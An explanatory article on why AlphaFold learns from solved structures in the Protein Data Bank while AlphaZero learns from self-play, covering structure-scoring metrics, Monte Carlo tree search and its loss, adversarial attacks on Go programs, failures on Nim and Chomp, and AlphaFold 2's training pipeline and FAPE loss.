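# Why AlphaFold differs from AlphaZero: learning from solved protein structures and learning from self-play

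## Two learning problems: playing a board game and predicting a protein's structure

AlphaZero and AlphaFold are artificial intelligence systems from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells. Both use neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training changes a little at a time. AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game and produced its own training examples by playing against itself, whereas AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

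### Proteins, folds and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. ORF8, a small protein of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, has 121 residues. Its sequence begins MKFL, one letter each for methionine, lysine, phenylalanine and leucine.

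When a protein chain folds, residues far apart in the sequence can end up touching (Rennie and Oliver, *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, 2025). The chain's overall three-dimensional arrangement is called its fold. Many longer proteins consist of several domains, compact stretches that each fold as a unit and can shift relative to one another. Proteins descended from a common ancestor, called homologues, keep substantially the same fold even when their sequences have diverged so far that the relationship is hard to detect, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). Many sequences therefore share the same fold, and the solved structure of a homologue, which modellers call a template, is a good guide to a new protein's structure.

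A protein's sequence is now cheap to determine because it can be read from the gene, but finding its structure is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the experimenter has to produce and purify the protein, get it to form crystals, and work out the structure from the way the crystals scatter X-rays. Electron microscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance do not require crystals, but they need their own machines, and every step involves trial and error. The equipment costs millions of dollars, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of the system's second version. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the main paper on AlphaFold 2, that a single structure takes months to years and that by 2021 experimenters had solved about 100,000 different proteins out of billions of known sequences.

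Since 1971, laboratories have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that records the positions of each molecule's atoms. It held around 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, and 250,441 in March 2026, according to PDB-101, the archive's educational website. According to RCSB PDB, the archive's American data centre, laboratories deposited 20,974 structures in 2025, 53% of them from X-ray crystallography and 45% from electron microscopy. The archive holds far fewer different proteins than entries, since one protein may appear many times, for instance with different drugs attached.

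Protein sequences whose structures haven't been solved also provide evidence about shape. A program collects homologues of the protein and arranges them in rows so that corresponding positions fall in the same column. This table is a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), and its depth is the effective number of sequences in it, discounting near-duplicates. Suppose residues 30 and 80 press against each other in the folded protein. A mutation that makes residue 30 bulkier may spoil the fit unless a second mutation makes residue 80 smaller, so over a long stretch of evolution the surviving proteins will tend to have both changes or neither. Columns 30 and 80 then vary together. From this, someone who has never seen the structure can guess that the two residues touch, and enough such guesses determine the fold.

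Researchers proposed this inference formally in the 1990s, but for years it worked badly. If residue 30 touches 80 and 80 touches 112, columns 30 and 112 may also vary together even though those residues are far apart. From around 2010, statistical methods that fitted all pairs of columns at once separated direct contacts from indirect ones much better, and by 2017 neural networks could extract good contact maps even from alignments with few homologues. Deeper alignments still help, and ORF8's structure is hard to predict because the protein has very few known relatives to align.

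### How to tell whether a prediction is good

In the early 1990s several groups reported success at predicting protein structures, but some of them had already known the structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and Krzysztof Fidelis therefore founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 as a blind test. Every two years the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved or will soon solve but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction. Some targets have an evolutionary relative whose solved structure can serve as a template. Targets without one fall under "free modelling", and Lupas and colleagues judged the predictions for these at the first CASP to be essentially random.

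Comparing two shapes takes some care. Imagine a protein of 100 residues and a model of it that fits very well except at one end. Once a computer has laid the model over the true structure, 95 of the residues lie 0.8 ångström from their correct places, and the last five, a loose tail, lie 20 ångströms away. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The oldest score is the root-mean-square deviation, or r.m.s.d. If $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and the true position of residue $i$, usually measured at its central carbon atom, and $N$ is the number of residues, then

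$$\text{r.m.s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}$$

For this model the result is about 4.5 Å, which looks poor because the formula squares the distances, so five bad residues outweigh 95 good ones. Jumper and colleagues therefore use the r.m.s.d. at 95% coverage, which ignores the worst-fitting 5% of the chain and is 0.8 Å here. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said predictions become useful to experimentalists when their average error is below 1 Å.

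CASP's main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. The model with the loose tail scores 95. Lupas and colleagues, assessors for the 2020 round, give a rough guide to the scale: 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall path of the chain is right, 70 means the local detail is mostly right as well, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. Moult informally treats a score of about 90 as rivalling an experiment.

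The template modelling score, or TM-score, runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{TM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}$$

The constant $d_0$ grows with the length of the chain so that scores for long and short proteins are comparable; for 100 residues it is about 3.7 Å. A residue in the right place adds nearly 1 to the sum, while a badly misplaced one adds nearly nothing, however far away it is. The example scores 0.91. Two unrelated proteins score around 0.2. Xu and Zhang found in *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?* (2010) that pairs scoring above 0.5 mostly have the same fold, so 0.5 is the usual threshold for a correct fold.

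These three scores all depend on laying one structure over the other, so a model with two perfect domains at the wrong angle to each other can score poorly. The local distance difference test (lDDT) is hardly affected by a wrong angle between domains. For each residue, it takes the distances to atoms within 15 Å in the true structure and checks whether the model reproduces them to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of distances reproduced, averaged over the four tolerances. In the tests of *QMEANDisCo*, a program that estimates the quality of models, a residue counts as correct above 60. AlphaFold outputs its own estimate of this score for every residue, the pLDDT. Rennie and Oliver advise reading a pLDDT above 70 as a sign that the backbone is right, and above 90 as a sign that the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another, are right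 too. Below 50, the stretch probably has no fixed structure.

### Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and self-play

Supervised learning trains a model to reproduce known answers, or labels. For each example, the training program feeds the network an input, measures the difference between the output and the label as a single number (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that number smaller. For ORF8, the input would be the sequence and its alignment, and the label would be the atom positions that crystallographers measured. A network can learn chess moves the same way. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The two sides have equal forces, but it is White's turn, and moving the rook to e8 gives checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. If a strong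 player once reached this position as White, the record of the game supplies the label "rook to e8", and a network trained on enough such records learns to imitate strong players.

In reinforcement learning, the system learns without labels. It chooses actions and occasionally receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. No label marks rook to e8 as the right move, but when the system plays it, the game ends and the reward is +1. If it pushes a pawn instead, the game continues and might end in a loss forty moves later, and the reward doesn't show which move caused the loss. Reinforcement learning therefore usually needs a great many attempts. For ORF8, an action might be a twist in the chain or a complete proposed shape, and something would then have to rate the result.

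Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system plays against itself. AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides, and the rules of the game determine the final score, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The game that ends with rook to e8 counts as +1 for White's choices and −1 for Black's, so the network can learn from it both how to deliver this checkmate and how to avoid it. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, and the supply of games depends only on computing power. This method does not apply directly to predicting the shape of ORF8, which is not the outcome of a contest between opponents.

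### From AlphaGo to AlphaFold 3

DeepMind built the game-playing systems and the protein systems over overlapping years.

| Year | System | Task | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Records of human games, then self-play |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | Self-play |
| 2017–18 | AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | Self-play |
| 2018 | AlphaFold 1 | Single proteins | PDB structures |
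| 2020–21 | AlphaFold 2 | Single proteins | PDB structures, plus confident predictions by an earlier version of itself |
| 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Proteins together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and drugs | PDB structures, plus predictions by earlier models |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. The following year AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0, showing that human game records were unnecessary for learning Go. AlphaZero extended this finding to chess and shogi. Starting from random play, it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours.

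Progress at CASP had largely stalled between the early 2000s and 2016. AlphaFold 1 came first in 2018 but produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. At the next round, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest free-modelling targets. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, wondered whether the anonymous team had cheated. Lupas and colleagues could test this because they had X-ray data for a receptor protein from a microbe's cell membrane, which they had failed for almost a decade to turn into a structure. Starting from the anonymous team's models, they solved it readily, and there was no published structure the team could have copied. DeepMind also reported high accuracy on another target that year, ORF8, despite its shallow alignment.

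In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members had left the company, and others had moved to other Google projects or to DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs. A DeepMind spokesperson said many of these moves were more than a year old. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reports that the public database and the prediction server remain available. The database holds more than 260 million predicted structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*.

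David Silver, Karen Simonyan, Laurent Sifre and Hassabis co-wrote both the AlphaZero and AlphaFold 1 papers, so the protein group is very unlikely to have overlooked self-play. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, a program that computes what follows from an action or state. Both problems have enormous solution spaces, with about 10^170 possible positions in Go and, in theory, some 10^300 possible shapes for a typical protein. For a board game, the rules are a perfect simulator, and AlphaZero used them to generate as many examples as it needed, whereas AlphaFold depended on existing data. Why could DeepMind not train AlphaFold the way it had trained AlphaZero? And since AlphaFold's examples are limited to structures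 that laboratories have solved, how accurate is it on a protein that resembles nothing in the archive?

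## How AlphaZero produces its own training data

AlphaZero trains in a loop. The network plays games against itself, training adjusts the network to fit the results, and the adjusted network plays the next games. DeepMind developed this loop for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), and used it for AlphaZero with small changes.

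### One cycle

The network takes a board position $s$ and returns a list of probabilities $p$, one for every move, and a value $v$ between −1 and +1. The value estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. The network's parameters are random when training starts, so neither output is meaningful at first.

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more simulated moves on lines that look promising. During training it runs 800 simulations for every move, which takes about 40 milliseconds in chess. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the program stores the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of simulations that have passed through the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average value of the positions those simulations reached, $Q(s,a)$. Every simulation starts from the position on the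 board and at each step follows the move that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The sum counts the visits to all moves from $s$, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for exploring. A move with a high probability and few visits gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as the move is visited more, so in the long run the choice depends mainly on the average value. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses that value to update $N$ and $Q$ for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the new position ends the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

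In the position from the previous section, White has 20 legal moves, and moving the rook to e8 gives checkmate. An untrained network might give each move a probability of 0.05 and value nearly every position at about 0. If $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1 and the search has tried each move once, every move has the same bonus, $0.05 \times \sqrt{20}/2 \approx 0.11$. Rook to e8 has an average value of exactly 1 because it ends the game in a win, while the other 19 moves average about 0. The next simulation and all later ones therefore follow rook to e8. The bonus for the other moves rises to only about 0.7 by the 800th simulation, too little to overtake a move worth 1, so rook to e8 finishes with 781 of the 800 visits.

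Dividing each visit count by the total gives a new list of move probabilities, $\pi$. In this example, rook to e8 has a probability of 0.98. AlphaZero picks its move at random according to these probabilities, then searches again from the resulting position for the other side. The random choice makes the games differ, as does noise that the program mixes into the network's probabilities at the start of each search.

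When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the outcome $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss by the player whose turn it was. The program stores each position with its $\pi$ and $z$ as a training example. Training then moves $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$, and the updated network plays new games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far before it could generate training data. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

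### The loss

Silver and colleagues combine the two aims, matching $\pi$ and matching $z$, in one loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gave them probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and valued the position at $v = 0.2$. The search produced $\pi = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and the player to move went on to win, so $z = 1$. The value term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The move term, with natural logarithms, is

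$$-(0.7\log 0.5 + 0.2\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.2) \approx 0.49 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.89$$

They add up to 1.53. The remaining term, regularisation, adds a small penalty for large parameters $\theta$, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

Because $\pi$ spreads over several moves, the move term cannot fall below 0.80 here, the value it reaches when $p$ equals $\pi$. Most of the avoidable loss therefore comes from the value term. The network rated the position as only slightly favourable, but the player won. An adjustment that lowers the loss raises $v$ and shifts probability towards the move that the search visited most.

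### Why the labels improve

If AlphaZero used its own $p$ as the label for $p$, the move term would already be at its minimum and training would change nothing. The search result $\pi$ is a better target because the search adds information that $p$ lacked. Some of this information is exact. In the checkmate position, the probability of rook to e8 rose from 0.05 to 0.98 because the program applied the rules and found a win. The rest comes from the network's evaluations of hundreds of positions further into the game, where the consequences of a move are usually easier to judge.

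The network's values improve first near the ends of games and then for earlier positions. Once the network gives a value of nearly +1 to positions where White can give checkmate, a search that starts a few moves earlier only has to reach one of those positions. The search then produces better labels for the earlier positions, while $z$ keeps the values tied to the results of finished games. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher for this reason. The method works because every game ends with an exact score, whereas no score for a proposed protein shape is both as exact and as easy to obtain.

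Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero's play using the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, the network alone, playing its most probable move without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which did use search, had a rating of 3,739. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero's network reached 5,185, a level at which it would almost never lose to the network alone. Even at the end of training, the search chose far better moves than the network did, so its choices were still useful as training labels.

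### What DeepMind supplied, and the scale of training

DeepMind built some knowledge of the games into AlphaZero. The program has the exact rules, which it uses to work out the position after each simulated move and to recognise and score finished games. The rules also shape the network's input and output. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. They record where each type of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it, along with facts such as which side may still castle. The output has an entry for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero. DeepMind also scaled the search noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and it counted chess and shogi games as drawn if they ran past a limit based on typical game length.

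Silver and colleagues list no other knowledge of the games, so the network had to learn for itself that a queen is worth more than a pawn. However, DeepMind had already tuned the settings of the learning method for AlphaGo Zero, and it reused them for all three games.

Training took 700,000 steps for each game. Each step used 4,096 positions, which comes to about 2.9 billion positions per game. The following figures are from the 2017 paper:

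| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Overtook a champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, after less than 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours |

The short training times depended on a great deal of hardware, most of it used to produce data. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to generate the games, and only 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network on them.

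AlphaZero played 100 games at one minute per move against Stockfish, the 2016 world champion chess program. It won 28, 25 of them with the white pieces, drew 72 and lost none. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a later, longer match with 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move, in which Stockfish had as many processor cores as in its championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves.

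AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second in that match, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network directs the search to a small number of promising lines, so it needs far fewer positions. Silver and colleagues suggest that how the search combines evaluations also matters. Stockfish's search looks for the best line against the best replies, so a single bad evaluation can carry back to the move it chooses. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel.

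### Self-play against learning from human games

To test whether the same network could have learned as much from human games, the AlphaGo Zero team trained the same network design by supervised learning on a large collection of games from KGS, an online Go server. For each position, the network learned to predict the human's move instead of the search result $\pi$, and the outcome of the human game instead of the outcome of self-play. The team then gave this network a search like AlphaGo Zero's and compared the two players.

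The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves. It picked the human's move in 60.4% of the KGS positions that the team had held back from training. In a separate set of professional games, it picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win those professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. It was also a much stronger player, overtaking the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training.

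These figures fit the idea that imitating humans limits how strong a network can become. A network that reproduces human moves perfectly will also reproduce human mistakes, whereas search can improve on any player's moves. The comparison held the network design constant but not the amount or quality of the data. The KGS data was a fixed collection of amateur games, while AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in those three days. The human game outcomes were so scarce that Silver and colleagues cut the weight of the value term to a hundredth to keep the network from overfitting to them. The experiment therefore shows that self-play beat this collection of human games, which was the realistic alternative, but it doesn't show that labels from outside the self-play loop are inherently worse.

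After its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning method, but it started from human games and included some hand-written Go features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

### Positions that self-play does not visit

In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A program that plays millions of games against an opponent of its own strength might also be expected to lose any obvious weaknesses, since each one would make it lose games until training removed it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by a version of AlphaZero's method.

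The researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play, so it faced weak early versions of KataGo before the strongest one. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule about passing and trained a new adversary.

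The new adversary exploits a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, the adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search and 97.3% when it ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. Even at 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

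The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help. Other Go programs are vulnerable too. People have since used ring attacks against several of them, and Wang and colleagues cite separate work in which Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 simulations per move.

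One possible explanation is that KataGo learns from the positions that arise when it plays itself. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, such attacks rarely occur, so misjudging them doesn't lose games and training doesn't correct the errors. The first attempted repair fits this explanation. In December 2022 the KataGo project began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack had already begun. The original adversary's success then fell steadily, to 0 wins in 50 games against a version from May 2023 running 32 simulations per move. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games, even at 4,096 simulations per move.

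Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's own defence by then covered more attack positions, and the network never lost to the original adversary. After further training, with 8% as much computing as the defence had used, the adversary won 92% of games. The team also built a defence of its own over nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations per move, though only 4% at 4,096.

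The team also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a long ring. They trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to play Go at professional strength. It lost 78% of games to an adversary even when it ran 65,536 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore. Both teams propose training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft.

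Missing positions cannot be the whole explanation, however. The network in the arms race had trained on many ring attacks, but slight variations in the size of the ring or the stones inside it still defeated it. Human players find all these variations about equally easy to handle. The network generalized poorly from positions it had visited to ones it had not, and Go's board is so large that self-play can visit only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, however long it runs.

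### Games where one position says little about the next

In some simple games, learning generalizes so poorly that the self-play loop breaks down. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, studied AlphaZero's method on Nim. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter overall wins. Nim is "impartial", meaning that both players always have the same moves available, unlike chess, where each side moves its own pieces.

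Perfect play in Nim needs only a short calculation. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, the player can win by making every count even. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so the player should take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

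The rule depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. Changing one heap by a single counter can turn a win into a loss, so the network learns almost nothing about a position from others that look like it. If one heap is hidden, the rest of the board may give no clue about who is winning, whereas half a Go board usually gives some idea.

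On small boards this does little harm because the network can memorise the answers. A board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters has only 3,840 possible positions, but one with ten heaps, continuing the pattern up to 19 counters, has about 3.7 billion. Zhou and Riis found that their AlphaZero-style program could handle only boards with fewer than ten heaps, and that changing the training settings hardly helped. On large boards the network's move probabilities and values were no better than random guesses. A search that relies on such values returns a $\pi$ that is no better than $p$, except near the end of the game, where it can reach the final position, so the labels and the network both stop improving. Zhou and Riis attribute the failure mainly to networks' difficulty with parity, and less to reinforcement learning itself. Self-play adds to the problem by supplying some wrong labels,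 and even a modest share of them can stop a network from learning parity.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) distinguishes a champion, which wins from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the right move in any legal position. Nobody can check whether AlphaZero is an expert at chess, since nobody knows the right move in most chess positions. The paper therefore uses two games for which a solver, a program that calculates perfect play, is available: Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp is an impartial game in which a player picks a square on a grid and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses.

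The team trained one version of AlphaZero on self-play alone. For another version they added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for choosing the solver's moves. For each version and game, they then compared 60 complete games with perfect play:

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Moves that matched perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play alone | 0 of 60 | 61% |
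| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play alone | 0 of 60 | 47% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% |
| Connect Four | Self-play alone | 0 of 60 | 79% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% |

On square Chomp boards, self-play alone was enough to find the winning moves, probably because square boards, unlike rectangular ones, have an easy winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other.

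The experiment also shows a flaw in the outcome label $z$. The rules determine the result of the final position exactly, but $z$ also labels every earlier position in the game, including ones the winner would have lost under perfect play. In the Connect Four games of the version trained on self-play alone, the player to move was in a theoretically lost position 814 times and won from 117 of them because the opponent missed the winning line. The label for $v$ in those 117 positions would be +1, although the value under perfect play is −1. Better play would remove such errors, but the network has to learn better play from these same labels.

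The solver's moves improved on self-play because they were correct, whereas human moves had not done so for Go. Kong and colleagues covered only two small games, with three random seeds for each setting, so the size of the gain may not hold elsewhere. Their last test used positions that self-play does not visit. They took the Chomp program that had played 60 perfect games on the 10 × 11 board and gave it positions produced by random moves. It found a best move in 29 of 35. Kong and colleagues suggest that the program had become reliable along the path of perfect play but brittle in positions that perfect play may never reach.

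## How AlphaFold learns from solved structures

Jumper and colleagues first trained a version of AlphaFold 2 by supervised learning on PDB structures alone. They then trained the final version the same way on a mixture of PDB structures and structures predicted by the first version.

### Preparing one example

AlphaFold trains on structures that the PDB released by 30 April 2018. Laboratories have solved some proteins hundreds of times and others only once, so the training program groups the chains into clusters in which about 40% or more of the residues are identical. It then draws each chain with a weight inversely proportional to the size of its cluster. Each chain in a cluster of 50 has a weight of 1/50, so together the 50 chains come up as often as one chain that has no close relatives in the archive.

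The program then keeps only a random stretch of 256 residues from the chain, because memory use grows roughly with the square of the length.

Next, search programs look for homologues in four collections of sequences, the largest of which is the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), with 2.2 billion sequences in about 66 million families. Many of the sequences come from soil and seawater samples. The search accepts some false matches to avoid missing true ones. Because it works the same way in training and in later use, the network is trained on the same kind of flawed alignments it later receives.

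Jumper and colleagues measured how much the environmental sequences help by predicting the 2020 CASP targets again with smaller collections. Removing BFD lowered the average GDT by 0.4 points, and removing MGnify, another environmental collection, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, so either collection can mostly make up for the loss of the other. Most targets' scores hardly changed, but a few changed by more than 20 points.

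The program also hides part of the alignment by selecting 15% of the letters and replacing most of them with a blank. It swaps some of the other selected letters for a different amino acid, so the network cannot assume that a visible letter is correct. These settings appear in the configuration file of Uni-Fold (DP Technology, 2021), which copied AlphaFold 2's defaults unchanged.

Finally, the program can add up to four templates. In training it picks them at random from the ones it found, but for a new prediction it takes the best. Jumper and colleagues trained five versions of the network with different random starting points, and only two of them use templates.

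### From the alignment to a shape

The network has two main parts, the Evoformer and the structure module. The Evoformer works on two tables. One is the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues, so a stretch of 256 residues has 65,536 entries. Each entry is a list of 128 numbers describing how the two residues relate. Without templates, each entry starts with little more than which amino acids the two residues are and how far apart they sit along the chain.

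The Evoformer has 48 blocks of the same design, each of which updates both tables. Information passes from the alignment to the pair table through a multiplication that works much like a correlation. For example, suppose the network marks a bulky residue with +1 and a small one with −1, and four homologues have +1, +1, −1, −1 in column 30 and −1, −1, +1, +1 in column 80. Multiplying the two entries in each row and averaging the results gives −1, a sign that the columns change together. If column 80 were −1, +1, −1, +1, the average would be 0. The real network learns its own markings and uses 32 of them at once, so it can detect patterns of change that no one programmed.

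The network updates the pair table using triangles of residues. If residue 30 lies 6 Å from residue 80, and residue 80 lies 7 Å from residue 112, then residues 30 and 112 cannot be more than 13 Å apart. To update the entry for a pair, the network therefore combines the entries for the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair. This makes contradictions easier to remove, though it doesn't force the entries to fit a single shape. The network also uses the pair table when it processes the alignment, giving more weight to pairs that already look close when it compares positions within a sequence.

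The structure module turns these tables into positions. It treats the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle of three atoms, with its own position and orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns each of them in eight steps. It also predicts the angles around the side-chain bonds, which determine where the remaining atoms go. The design lets neighbouring triangles drift apart because changing one part of an unbroken chain would mean recalculating how the rest connects. After the prediction, a short run of a physics program repairs broken bonds and overlapping atoms, but it doesn't improve the GDT or lDDT.

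The network then feeds its output back in as extra input and runs again, by default three more times. To see how the structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gives 192 intermediate structures across the four passes. For LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, the right shape appears within the first few blocks. For ORF8, which has a shallow alignment, the network keeps rearranging pieces of the chain through nearly all the blocks.

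Like AlphaZero's search, the repeated passes use more computation to get a better answer. But AlphaZero's search can reach the end of a game and obtain an exact result, while AlphaFold 2 only revises its own estimate. It gets outside feedback on whether a revision was an improvement only in training, when its predictions are compared with coordinates determined in the laboratory.

### The main loss: FAPE

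The prediction and the laboratory's structure may face in different directions, and a loss that compared raw coordinates would punish a perfect model for being turned by 90 degrees. The frame-aligned point error (FAPE) avoids this by measuring every atom's position from every residue. It attaches a frame, a small set of axes, to each backbone triangle. Let $T_i$ be the predicted frame of residue $i$ and $x_j$ the predicted position of atom $j$, and let a star mark the laboratory's version. Then $T_i^{-1}x_j$ is the position of atom $j$ in the coordinates of residue $i$, and the error is

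$$d_{ij} = \left\lVert T_i^{-1}x_j - (T_i^{*})^{-1}x_j^{*} \right\rVert$$

Turning or shifting the whole prediction changes no $d_{ij}$. The loss averages these errors over all frames and atoms, after limiting each one to 10 Å and dividing by 10 Å:

$$\text{FAPE} = \frac{1}{10\ \text{Å}}\;\underset{i,j}{\text{mean}}\;\min(d_{ij},\,10\ \text{Å})$$

*The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), which walks through the algorithms in the original paper's supplement, gives both constants as 10 Å. DP Technology's configuration file gives the same values.

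In an example with one frame and two atoms, the solved structure has the first atom at (5, 0, 0) and the second at (0, 20, 0), in ångströms, as seen from that frame. The prediction puts them at (5, 3, 0) and (0, 20, 15). The errors are 3 Å and 15 Å, and the limit cuts the second to 10 Å. The loss is (3 + 10) / 2 / 10 = 0.65. If training moves the first atom 1 Å closer to its true position, the loss falls to 0.60. If it moves the second atom 3 Å closer, the loss stays at 0.65, because its 12 Å error is still over the limit.

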